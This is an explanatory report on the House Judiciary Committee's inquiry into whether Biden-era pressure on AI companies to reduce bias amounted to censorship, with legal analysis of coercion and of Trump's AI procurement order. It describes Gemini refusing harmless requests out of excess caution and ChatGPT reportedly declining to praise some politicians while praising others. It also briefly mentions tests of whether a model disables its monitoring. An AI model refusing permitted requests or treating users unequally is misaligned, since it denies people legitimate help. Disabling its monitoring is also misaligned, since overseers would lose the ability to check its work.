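# The dispute over whether AI safety and bias work is censorship: the House Judiciary Republicans' investigation and its critics

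## The investigation and the terms in dispute

On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the US House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen companies that build or sell artificial intelligence. He wanted to know whether the Biden administration, which had left office two months earlier, had pressed them to censor their AI systems' output. Jordan and his Republican colleagues hold that federal officials did so when they urged developers to reduce "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Democrats on the committee, civil liberties groups and AI researchers dispute that description, though not all for the same reasons. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so the inquiry is formally about the White House's conduct. *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises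 the question as whether the executive branch "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor speech.

The letters asked for a great deal. Each company had two weeks, until 27 March, to produce its documents on "the moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of the content, inputs or outputs of any AI model, training dataset, algorithm or product. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, that took in messages to and from the administration, internal discussion of those messages, and exchanges with third parties. The period ran from 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office. (Its first year was the last full year of Donald Trump's first term.)

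The recipients were Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These are the 16 companies that signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments, a set of pledges on AI risk. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. That explains why Jordan wrote to Adobe and Nvidia, which, as Engadget pointed out, do not run speech platforms, but not to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which never signed.

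### Requests and subpoenas

Jordan sent the sixteen companies letters that requested documents and asked them to preserve their records. Engadget mistakenly reported that he had sent subpoenas. MLex correctly reported, on the day the letters went out, that he "wrote to" the companies. The House Judiciary Committee's running list of correspondence, *Letters*, describes the sixteen as letters "for information" and uses the word "Subpoena" for other entries from the same weeks. Engadget's mistake is understandable, because Jordan had subpoenaed Alphabet, Google's parent company, only a week earlier, on 6 March, over what the list calls a "Censorship Campaign with Biden-Harris Administration".

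Unlike a letter of request, a congressional subpoena is legally binding. According to Micah Lasher's (2026) campaign paper on congressional oversight, recipients must comply, failure to do so can bring civil or criminal consequences, and House rules let a committee issue subpoenas either by majority vote or at the chair's discretion. A company that receives a letter of request can send everything, send a little, negotiate the scope or decline, without penalty. The preservation notice is a request not to delete relevant records in the meantime, so that they still exist if a subpoena comes later.

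The gap between a request and an order is narrower in practice, because the person making the request can usually follow it with an order. Jordan's committee has done this with other industries. It wrote to eight health insurers about fraud on 15 December 2025, and by 9 February 2026 its list included letters to the same eight "on Subpoena". It wrote to the eight Ivy League universities about possible financial collusion in April 2025, and by 1 July it had sent letters about subpoenas to Harvard, Brown and the University of Pennsylvania. The sixteen AI companies would therefore have had good reason to take a request seriously.

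The committee's list of subpoenas for January 2025 to 22 July 2026 includes none on the Biden administration's dealings with AI companies after the letters of 13 March. This is decent evidence that the committee did not follow its requests with subpoenas in this case, but it is not proof, because the list has gaps. For instance, it omits a subpoena to OpenAI in November 2025 that the press reported at the time.

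It is also unclear whether the committee has published any findings from the sixteen companies' replies. The list doesn't settle this, because it records only what Jordan sent. The letters themselves are questions, not evidence that the pressure took place. The committee had already stated its conclusion three months earlier, in its December 2024 staff report.

### The sequence, and a second investigation beside it

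The letters came about a year into the committee's work on AI. The table lists them with the committee's other main steps, several of which concern a different subject.

| Date | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hearing and staff report | Federal funding of automated tools for moderating online speech |
| March 2024 | Letter to Alphabet | Google's Gemini model, after an outcry over its images of people |
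| December 2024 | Interim staff report, "Censorship's Next Frontier" | The claim that federal pressure to reduce bias in AI amounts to censorship |
| 26 February 2025 | Subpoenas to eight technology companies | Foreign governments' speech rules |
| 6 March 2025 | Subpoena to Alphabet | Alleged censorship with the Biden administration |
| 13 March 2025 | Letters to sixteen AI companies | Alleged Biden administration pressure on AI |
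| 5 November 2025 | Subpoena to OpenAI | Foreign governments' speech rules |
| 16 March 2026 | Letters to ten technology companies about existing subpoenas | Foreign governments' speech rules |

The last two steps sought different information than the March 2025 letters did, though some of the same companies received them and both used the word "censorship." The subpoena to OpenAI demanded information on the company's dealings with foreign governments. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported Jordan's concern that measures against disinformation and harmful content in places like the European Union, the UK and Brazil would also limit what Americans can say and read, because companies tend to apply one policy worldwide.

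In March 2026, as part of the same inquiry, Jordan wrote to ten companies to remind them that their subpoenas were "continuing in nature" and so covered new messages as well as old ones. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), he was responding to reports that officials who enforce the EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, had moved some of their conversations to an encrypted app with disappearing messages. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were also among the sixteen companies of 2025. The other four were Reddit, Rumble, TikTok and xAI.

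The committee announced that the companies had produced thousands of internal documents and communications with European officials. The companies produced them in response to subpoenas about foreign regulators, so a reference to "the committee's AI subpoenas" may not bear on the claim about Biden. Judging by the public list, the committee has focused on the foreign rules since March 2025.

### The change of chair

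The chair of a House committee comes from the majority party and has most of the say over hearings and subpoenas. The ranking member leads the committee's minority members. On the Judiciary Committee that is Jamie Raskin, a Democrat from Maryland. His party's caucus elected him unanimously in December 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Jamie Raskin's *Rep. Jamie Raskin to Lead Democrats on House Judiciary Committee* (2024). A ranking member can write letters and open what he calls investigations, but he cannot issue a subpoena on his own authority. Raskin too was sending requests when he questioned Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle in September 2026 about secrecy agreements that stop local officials from discussing planned data centres, a case described in the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026).

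Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control, with the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). On 12 November, The Irish Times described Raskin as the expected committee chair in *Democrats pledge to expose ‘absolute avalanche of corruption’ under Donald Trump* (2026). The next day, Zimmermann (2026) reported his formal bid for colleagues' support in *Raskin asks colleagues to back him for House Judiciary Committee chairman*. The committee's Democrats still called him ranking member in a statement of 1 December.

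Raskin's announced plans mostly concern Trump. The Irish Times reported that he intends a sweeping investigation of the president and his allies, but has warned his party against the "distraction" of impeachment. Two of his targets involve the AI industry. He has promised to investigate the administration's dealings with the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *Jamie Raskin Promises To Investigate Jensen Huang And Nvidia* (Easley, 2026). Common Dreams reported that Democrats on the Judiciary and Oversight committees have been studying a 181-page dossier on high prices that names AI laboratories among many other businesses.

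None of these plans covers bias work in AI models, and Raskin may not pursue the letters of March 2025. The closest he has come to the underlying issue, government pressure on private speech, is an inquiry he opened in August 2026 into the Justice Department's investigations of antisemitism at universities. He called those investigations "fake" and accused the department of using them to curtail academic freedom, according to Jewish Insider's *Raskin claims administration’s campus antisemitism probes were ‘fake,’ schools were framed* (2026). The law firm Wiley, in *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, expected both parties to keep investigating officials who seem to pressure companies over content. It thought a Democratic majority would probably focus on the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. Congressional investigations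 of government pressure on speech will therefore probably continue after Jordan's chairmanship, but with different officials under scrutiny.

### How a developer shapes a model's answers

Readers need some idea of how AI companies shape what a model produces to judge whether pressure on those companies could amount to censorship. The companies do this in four main ways.

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word in a text. The developer runs a huge amount of writing through it, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of numbers to improve later predictions. The choice of that writing is the first influence on the model's answers. If the developer removes most pornography from the collection, the model becomes worse at producing it. If the collection is heavy in English-language news, the model can supply more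 facts about Ohio than about Laos. Developers can't avoid making some choice, because nobody trains on everything ever written, and the web is itself a lopsided sample of what people think.

A model with only this training is awkward to use. It may well follow a question with five more, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further on ratings. In the classic version, people mark the better of two answers to the same request, a second program learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model to produce answers that this program would score highly. Other AI models now do much of the rating, using written rules. The model's behavior depends a lot on the raters' instructions. If raters are told to mark down answers that assume every nurse is a woman, the finished model will make that assumption less often.

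Hidden instructions require no training. Before a user's message reaches the model, the company's software can add instructions in front of it, such as to keep a formal tone or avoid recommending particular stocks. Image generators often also rewrite the request. If someone types "a doctor", a language model expands this into a paragraph about the doctor's age, clothes, sex and surroundings, and the image model works from that paragraph. Unless the company discloses the paragraph, the user sees only the picture and cannot tell which details the software added.

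The last method is a filter on outputs. A separate program, usually a smaller model, checks each answer or image before the user sees it, estimates how likely it is to break a rule, and blocks it if that likelihood is above a set threshold. The underlying model is unchanged and might produce the same output again.

These methods leave different traces, which matters to an investigation that relies on document requests. A hidden instruction is text that an employee wrote on a particular day, and a company can hand it over. The effect of half a million ratings is somewhere in the model's numbers and can't be singled out, although the guidelines for the raters are ordinary documents. Jordan's wording covers all of these methods, naming training datasets, algorithms, inputs and outputs. Read literally, it applies to nearly every decision a developer makes between collecting the data and displaying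 an answer.

### Bias mitigation, AI safety work, trust and safety

Developers use those methods for quite different ends, and much of the public argument runs three of them together.

Bias mitigation means finding and reducing an AI system's unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups. Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applications. A tester submits the same CV several hundred times, changing only the name, and finds that CVs with names common among Black Americans get lower scores. The developer then adjusts the model's training until the gap closes. The phrases "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" refer to this kind of work, which is the main subject of the December 2024 report.

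AI safety work is testing and training AI systems to keep them from causing serious harm or acting against their developers' intent. One team might check whether a model will give a novice useful help in growing a dangerous virus. Another might give a model a long programming task and watch whether it switches off the software monitoring it. Neither test concerns how the model treats social groups.

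Trust and safety is an older name that social media companies gave to the staff who write and enforce their rules on abusive, illegal or harmful content and use. At an AI company, such a team might close the account of a man who has been making fake nude pictures of his classmates.

These kinds of work sometimes overlap. A chatbot may decline to write a joke about an ethnic group because it was trained against stereotypes or because a content rule forbids it, and the two refusals look the same to a user. One filter can also serve several purposes, and in a small company one person may be responsible for all the kinds of work. But a developer can drop one kind and keep another. It could stop testing for racial gaps in CV scores and still refuse to help with the virus.

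Jordan does not draw these distinctions in his letters. "Moderation", "suppression" and "reduced circulation" are terms from trust and safety, where a platform hides a user's post or shows it to fewer people. He applies them to AI models and to bias reduction, where there may be no user's post to hide. The same wording also covers safety work, since refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen restricts a model's output.

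## Is reducing bias in AI a form of censorship? The committee's argument and the Gemini case

The committee's staff make two claims in the December 2024 report. The first is that government and technology companies use AI to censor people, with software finding posts so that someone can take them down. The staff call this "AI-powered censorship". The second is that federal pressure has produced "censored AI", meaning chatbots and image generators that withhold or alter their answers because officials wanted them to. Bias mitigation matters mainly to the second claim, but the committee targeted the censorship tools first.

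### AI as a tool for censoring people

The Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, a Judiciary panel that Jordan also chaired, published a staff report on such tools on 6 February 2024. The report focused on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research. At a hearing that day, Katelynn Richardson, a Daily Caller reporter who had written about the grants, testified that the NSF gave twelve teams $750,000 each in September 2021 for work against misinformation, under a programme known as Track F, and gave six of them another $5 million each in 2022 (House Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024). The grants total $39 million, which matches the "nearly $40 million" that The Washington Times (2024) reported from the staff's findings.

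The staff concentrated on four grantees, which received $13 million between them.

| Grantee | Tool | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | WiseDex | $750,000 | Helping platforms flag more posts as harmful misinformation |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Search Lit | $750,000 | Helping students recognise misinformation |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | CourseCorrect | $5.75 million | Helping journalists find and correct misinformation |
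| Meedan, a non-profit software company | Co-Insights | $5.75 million | Searching the web for claims that fact-checkers might examine |

The committee took its best line from the Michigan team's pitch to the NSF for WiseDex. The team described its customers as people at platforms who wanted to hand hard decisions to an outsider, "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Jordan read this out at the hearing, and the criticism is fair, since the researchers chose the word "censorship" themselves. But they were offering to take over decisions that private platforms were already making about their own sites. WiseDex also failed to win second-phase funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024).

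The committee showed that the government paid for moderation tools, some of which platforms might have used to take down lawful posts, but it did not show that anyone lost a post because of them. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, tried to get Lee Fang, a journalist whom the majority had invited, to say that the tools had removed people's speech, but Fang would only say that "the potential is there". Pressed again, he said that it would of course be abridgement if there were evidence that the programmes had censored Americans. Issa answered that "clearly there was" and turned to another witness. The NSF told the Washington Examiner that it "does not engage in censorship". The Trump administration later cancelled many misinformation grants, and officials argued that the research had led to the censorship of conservatives. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reported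 no evidence that any of the studies had done so.

The staff had stronger documentary evidence for a different complaint, that the NSF hid the programme from unfriendly reporters. In February 2023 an NSF programme director told the universities that the agency was not answering people "interested in attacking our programs", and advised them to ignore such requests too. The Washington Times reported that officials removed videos about the projects, but Richardson testified that they had considered removing them. A public agency shouldn't behave like that, but evading journalists' questions is different from suppressing what they write.

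Three senior Democrats on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens, replied the next day in a statement, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024). They accused Jordan of intimidating scientists, as they said Republicans had earlier done to climate researchers. They wrote that the people targeted, some of them students, had received death threats from online mobs, and that oversight of the NSF belonged to their own committee, not Jordan's. Their charge concerns what the investigation did to researchers, not the WiseDex pitch, and it could be right even if the staff read every slide correctly.

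Democrats at the hearing engaged even less with the grants and spent most of their time on what Donald Trump might do in a second term. Their witness, Norman Eisen of the Brookings Institution, said that, from a quick look at the staff report, much of the evidence seemed to concern legitimate sponsorship of research.

### The case that the models are censored

Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, presents the December report as a follow-up to the NSF one (Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*). Its argument about AI models needs different premises, though, because there is no longer a person whose post disappears. Set out in order, they are:

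1. Mitigation changes or withholds output that would have been lawful.
2. Terms such as "harmful bias" are too vague to be neutral, so whoever applies them imposes a viewpoint.
3. The government asked for the mitigation.
4. The companies were in no position to refuse.

Whether companies could refuse is a legal question about coercion, but the rest of the argument depends on what the models did and why.

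Bias mitigation changes lawful output. A chatbot can legally tell a joke that relies on a stereotype, and an image generator can legally draw every nurse as a woman, but developers train models to do less of both. The committee's staff also say in the report, however, that a developer's choices of training data and permitted prompts are protected speech. If so, a company that trains stereotypes out of its own model is exercising a First Amendment right, much as a newspaper editor does when she cuts a paragraph, and its mitigation becomes censorship only if the government caused it.

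That is a large concession, because it means that slanted answers alone, however many there are, cannot show censorship. Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won't Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan*, one of the harsher criticisms of the committee, likewise argued that a company has a free speech right to build an AI that praises one party and mocks the other.

The staff's description of the mechanism is also misleading. They portray censorship as code inserted into a neutral model, but most mitigation doesn't work this way. Training on raters' judgments leaves no separate piece that someone could delete to recover the original answers. The earlier model wasn't neutral either, because it had absorbed whatever slant its data had.

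"Inserted" would be a reasonable word if officials had asked a company to add output filters or hidden instructions, since a company can remove either one without retraining the model.

The complaint about vagueness is the committee's best point. "Harmful bias" has a fairly clear meaning when a tester changes the name on a CV and the score drops, but a much less clear one when a user asks for a picture of a doctor. The company has to decide whether half the doctors should be women, and whether their ethnicity should reflect doctors in the United States, people in the world, or the country the user is writing from. Each choice will look political to somebody. *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of "Weaponized" Government*, from the free-market R Street Institute, raised the same difficulty about "alignment", the usual term for making AI act on human values. Everyone supports the idea,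 but the agreement ends when they have to say which values. Even Techdirt, which called the premise of the February hearing "preposterous", conceded that every approach to reducing bias has trade-offs and will treat some people unfairly.

Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free speech group FIRE and describes himself as left-wing, drew on his experience with university campuses. He told the subcommittee that colleges had stretched vague hate speech rules to cover quite moderate opinions, and that Biden, in his October 2023 executive order on AI, took for granted that hate speech should be regulated. His larger worry, set out in his written statement (Lukianoff, 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*), was that a regulatory panic could let a few people decide what everyone else may ask, "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment'", and leave a handful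 of companies in control of the technology.

Vagueness is also a problem for the committee. When officials ask only for less "harmful bias", the company has to decide what that means, which makes it harder to hold the officials responsible for any particular result. A nervous company might do far more than the officials intended, but anyone who claims this happened has to show that it did.

The government did ask AI companies to reduce harmful bias. This was among the subjects of the voluntary commitments, and the 2023 executive order tied AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights". Eisen responded at the hearing that the First Amendment allows officials to tell AI companies their views on safety and other concerns. The committee needed an example of government requests changing what a model produced, and it thought it had found one at Google.

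### What happened with Gemini

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reported that later that month users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed unwilling to draw white people at all. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's creation of images of people, but not the chatbot as a whole, according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

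Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people. Its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly out of place, which would explain the Vikings. The model had also gradually become much more cautious than Google intended, so it misclassified harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

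Raghavan did not specify what the "tuning" consisted of. The pictures look as if software had rewritten users' requests. A program that adds "of various ethnicities" to every request for people will also add it to "a Viking" unless its developers have made an exception. This is a guess from the results, and extra training could have produced similar pictures.

Google had an interest in presenting the episode as an engineering mistake, but its account is believable. Anyone using the image generator to promote diversity would have been unlikely to choose pictures of people in Nazi uniforms. Google didn't intend those results, but it had deliberately made the people in its pictures more varied, which is a form of bias mitigation, and it did so badly. Jordan was right that somebody had made a choice, but he still had to show that the White House was behind it.

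Jordan set out his theory in a letter to Alphabet's lawyer on 2 March. The conservative outlet NewsBusters quoted the letter at length. Jordan wrote that Alphabet had "intentionally biased its AI model" and that recent reporting alleged the White House "may have influenced" Gemini's development (NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info on How Biden Admin* (2024)). He told the company that an existing subpoena covered documents about Gemini and requested interviews with the head of the Gemini product and the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team.

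After the committee had interviewed a Google employee, its staff wrote in the December report that federal efforts "may have caused" the outputs, which was hardly more definite than the claim in March.

The employee's account to the committee mostly suggests that the White House pledge did not start Google's work on harmful bias. The employee said that Google was already meeting all of its commitments to the White House except external testing, which means letting outsiders probe a model for faults. By this account, Google was already working on harmful bias when it signed the pledge in July 2023.

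The testimony doesn't fully rule out White House influence. It came from one person, who may not have known about every conversation between Google and the government. A company that already meets a commitment may still do more of the same work after signing it, or feel less free to stop. Officials could also have pressed Google in private, or the executive order, issued three months before the image feature launched, could have made Google's managers more anxious. Any of these would make "may have caused" true. But the phrase rules out very little, and a simpler explanation is that Google wanted to sell one product to the whole world without offending its users.

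The committee has presented stronger evidence in another case. At the February hearing, Jordan read an email that a White House official sent to Twitter on 23 January 2021, the administration's third full day. The official asked the company to get moving on removing a particular tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. "ASAP". That request has a sender, a date and a target. The equivalent for Gemini would be a message from an official asking for more varied pictures, followed by a Google engineer making a change in response. The staff's use of "may have" suggests that they didn't have such evidence.

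### The poems about Jim Jordan

Two weeks before the Gemini affair, Lukianoff had given the subcommittee a smaller example of bias. FIRE had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to write a poem about why Jordan was the best politician in the country, and ChatGPT refused. FIRE then made the same request for the other members of the committee. Lukianoff said ChatGPT refused only for Republicans, and he named Jordan and Dan Bishop of North Carolina. He said it wrote "generic" poems about Hageman and Matt Gaetz of Florida and praised every Democrat. Lukianoff called the example comical but considered the underlying bias serious, because people would come to rely on such systems for all sorts of decisions.

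Before the hearing ended, Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, produced a ChatGPT poem praising Jordan, but he wouldn't let her read it aloud. She later submitted poems about 11 of the subcommittee's 12 Republicans, including all four Lukianoff had named, and one about herself. Her staff had used ChatGPT 3.5. Techdirt also asked for a poem about Jordan that week and got one without difficulty.

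In response, Lukianoff told Bishop that ChatGPT would respond differently at different times and that he had screenshots of the refusals. He said the inconsistency "consistently favors one side over the other".

He may have been right about that, but his test couldn't show it. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail minutes later. The subcommittee had 12 Republicans and 9 Democrats. If FIRE made one request for each member and two were refused purely by chance, both refusals would involve Republicans about 31 per cent of the time. If the two generic poems also count as failures, all four would involve Republicans about 8 per cent of the time, which is suggestive at best. A proper test would repeat each request dozens of times and report every result, along with the version of the model. Lukianoff gave the subcommittee no such counts, and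 his written statement does not mention the poems. Plaskett's poems have the same weakness, since her staff could have kept trying until ChatGPT complied.

The wording of a request also affects the answer. Willison (2023), in *19th August 2023*, summarised a critique by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of a paper that claimed to find a liberal bias in ChatGPT. The paper tested an older model, not ChatGPT, and made it choose between degrees of agreement and disagreement with political statements. Narayanan and Kapoor found that models were far more likely to answer without bias when the question was open-ended. A request for a poem about the best politician in the country is also unusual, and the response may not show much about how a model handles a question on tax policy.

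Earlier tests had shown signs of a lean, though. On 31 January 2023 an editor at AllSides, a site that compares political coverage, asked ChatGPT for poems admiring Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It wrote the one about Biden but declined the one about Trump, citing neutrality (AllSides' *Biased AI?*). Two weeks later The Washington Times (2023) reported that ChatGPT would draft a bill to give citizenship rights to "Dreamers", immigrants brought to the country illegally as children, but not one to detain and deport illegal immigrants. These too are single attempts, but they resemble what Lukianoff described a year later.

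The dates are a problem for the committee because both tests came about five months before the first companies signed the voluntary commitments and more than eight months before the executive order. Federal officials had, however, already criticised biased algorithms in the White House's "AI Bill of Rights", a policy document published in October 2022. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and a harsh critic of ChatGPT's politics, nevertheless blamed OpenAI. He told The College Fix, for its article *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden*, that the company had "deliberately retrained" a more neutral model to follow left-wing ideology. If he was right and OpenAI did this of its own accord, it was within its rights under the committee staff's own view of the First Amendment.

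## When government pressure becomes censorship: the Biden commitments and the "Preventing Woke AI" order

The committee's last premise is that AI companies could not realistically refuse the Biden administration. Under the First Amendment, federal officials may ask a company, even forcefully, to change what its models produce, but they may not threaten it into suppressing speech. The Supreme Court set out that rule in cases about paperbacks and gun insurance. It also binds the Trump administration, which since July 2025 has set its own conditions for the AI models that federal agencies buy. This reasoning assumes that a developer's choices about its model count as speech, and the committee's staff and many of their critics agree that they do.

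### Persuasion and coercion

The line between government pressure and censorship goes back to the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute a bookseller. But it told the distributor that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions, that the local police had the lists, and that cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued.

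The justices rejected the commission's claim that it had only given advice. In the extract published in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, they call the arrangement a "scheme of state censorship effectuated by extralegal sanctions". They still allowed ordinary contact, such as police officers helping a distributor comply with a valid law.

The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed the rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's of London she would be less interested in their technical violations if they stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed to cut back. At that stage of the case, the Court had to assume the NRA's account was true. It held that an official violates the First Amendment when her conduct,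 viewed in context, could be "reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech.

Lower courts usually consider four things: the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. None of these is decisive, and a threat need not be explicit. An offer of leniency can also be coercive. In a brief supporting the NRA's appeal, the Biden administration's own lawyers argued that an official who offers to "look the other way" in return for compliance is no different under the Constitution from one who threatens to prosecute.

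Four weeks later, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case that is easy to read too much into. Two states and five social media users had sued over Biden officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some of the officials' messages were menacing. One official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it", and White House spokespeople publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law. But Facebook had tightened its COVID-19 rules before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule.

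The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them. It did not decide the main question, whether the officials had coerced anyone. It also did not rule on the lower court's broader test, which makes the government responsible for a company's decision if officials "significantly encouraged" it by taking active control. The ruling was a defeat for Jordan, who had filed a brief against the administration.

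For past harm, the Supreme Court said such plaintiffs must show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform suppressed their speech on it. The committee has not shown that this happened with Gemini.

### What the Biden administration asked for

The first seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023. They agreed to test their models for dangerous flaws before release, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks. They would also guard their models against theft and make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses. Finally, they would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, prioritize research on AI's risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

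Two of the eight commitments mentioned bias. Companies were to discuss effects on fairness and bias in their public reports, and their research was to include work on avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". The commitments did not specify any answer that a model should give or withhold. Companies were to follow them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

The committee's case that a threat lay behind the commitments rests mostly on context. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said in July 2023 that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce them. The committee is right that it is odd to promise to enforce something voluntary. The companies were also dealing with the federal government on other matters, including antitrust and consumer protection cases. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks a public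 promise to them, so the pledge could have legal consequences once a company had made it. In October 2023, Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. The companies may have thought that signing would be less burdensome than refusing.

But Zients did not name a company or a punishment. He also said legislation was necessary, which suggests he considered his existing powers inadequate. His remark covered the whole package, most of which concerns security and testing, not what a chatbot says about race or sex. The reporting rule in the executive order was legally binding, but it required information about models, not changes to their answers.

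The companies' behaviour is better evidence. In the New York case, the chairman of Lockton, an insurance broker, made what the NRA called a "distraught" phone call to say he was dropping the group for fear of losing his company's licence. Nothing comparable has emerged from an AI company. Apple signed a year after the first seven and xAI never signed, so companies could apparently wait or stay out. The Google employee the committee interviewed said the company was already doing nearly everything in the pledge.

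On the public evidence, the Biden commitments were persuasion with a vague threat attached, and probably fell short of coercion. A private message in which an official tied a merger review to a model's answers would change that conclusion. The committee would have a somewhat stronger case under the "significantly encouraged" test, if the Supreme Court ever adopted it. But the companies decided for themselves what "harmful bias" meant, so it would still be hard to see officials as having taken active control. A court may never rule on the matter, because Biden has left office and there is no continuing pressure for an injunction to stop.

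### What the Trump administration requires

Trump signed the "Preventing Woke AI" order on 23 July 2025. He said "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" and encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is calmer. Its first example of the problem is images like those Gemini produced, though it doesn't name Google. It requires agencies to buy only language models built on two principles.

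The first is "truth-seeking", which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means a model should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

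Under the order's exception for visible judgments, a vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's hidden instructions, specifications or test results. A company could in theory keep a slant that it admitted to, but it would still have to meet the truth-seeking principle.

On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to obtain at least four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the model's hidden instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests with paired political prompts. These tests make the same request about each party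 and compare the answers, a more careful version of the poems about Jordan. Agencies can also ask what a vendor changed to satisfy a foreign regulator, which is the subject of Jordan's other investigation.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy issued its version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on 8 May. The neutrality rule changed during this process.

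| Document | Neutrality rule | Consequence for a vendor that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | No manipulation of answers for "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Loss of the contract after a chance to fix the problem, plus the cost of removing the model |
| Vought's guidance, December 2025 | The same rule without "such as DEI" | Loss of the contract if the vendor refuses to correct the problem |
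| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favour or disfavour towards any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | Withheld payment, suspension of AI functions, a bad performance record or loss of the contract |

The later wording is easier to defend in court, because judges are most suspicious when the government singles out one viewpoint. But Vought was carrying out an order that still names DEI and defines it broadly. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI concepts, and scholars study and debate both. A model that summarised that research fairly might satisfy the first principle and violate the second. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asked what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. The committee's staff made the same complaint about "harmful bias", and it is just as fair here.

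The Energy Department's clause is stricter than Trump's order in one respect. It makes an exception when a user asks for a particular perspective, but not when the vendor has disclosed a slant. If officials find systematic bias, the vendor must fix it at its own expense. The clause is also unclear about who writes the tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", and whoever chooses the questions will largely decide what counts as neutral.

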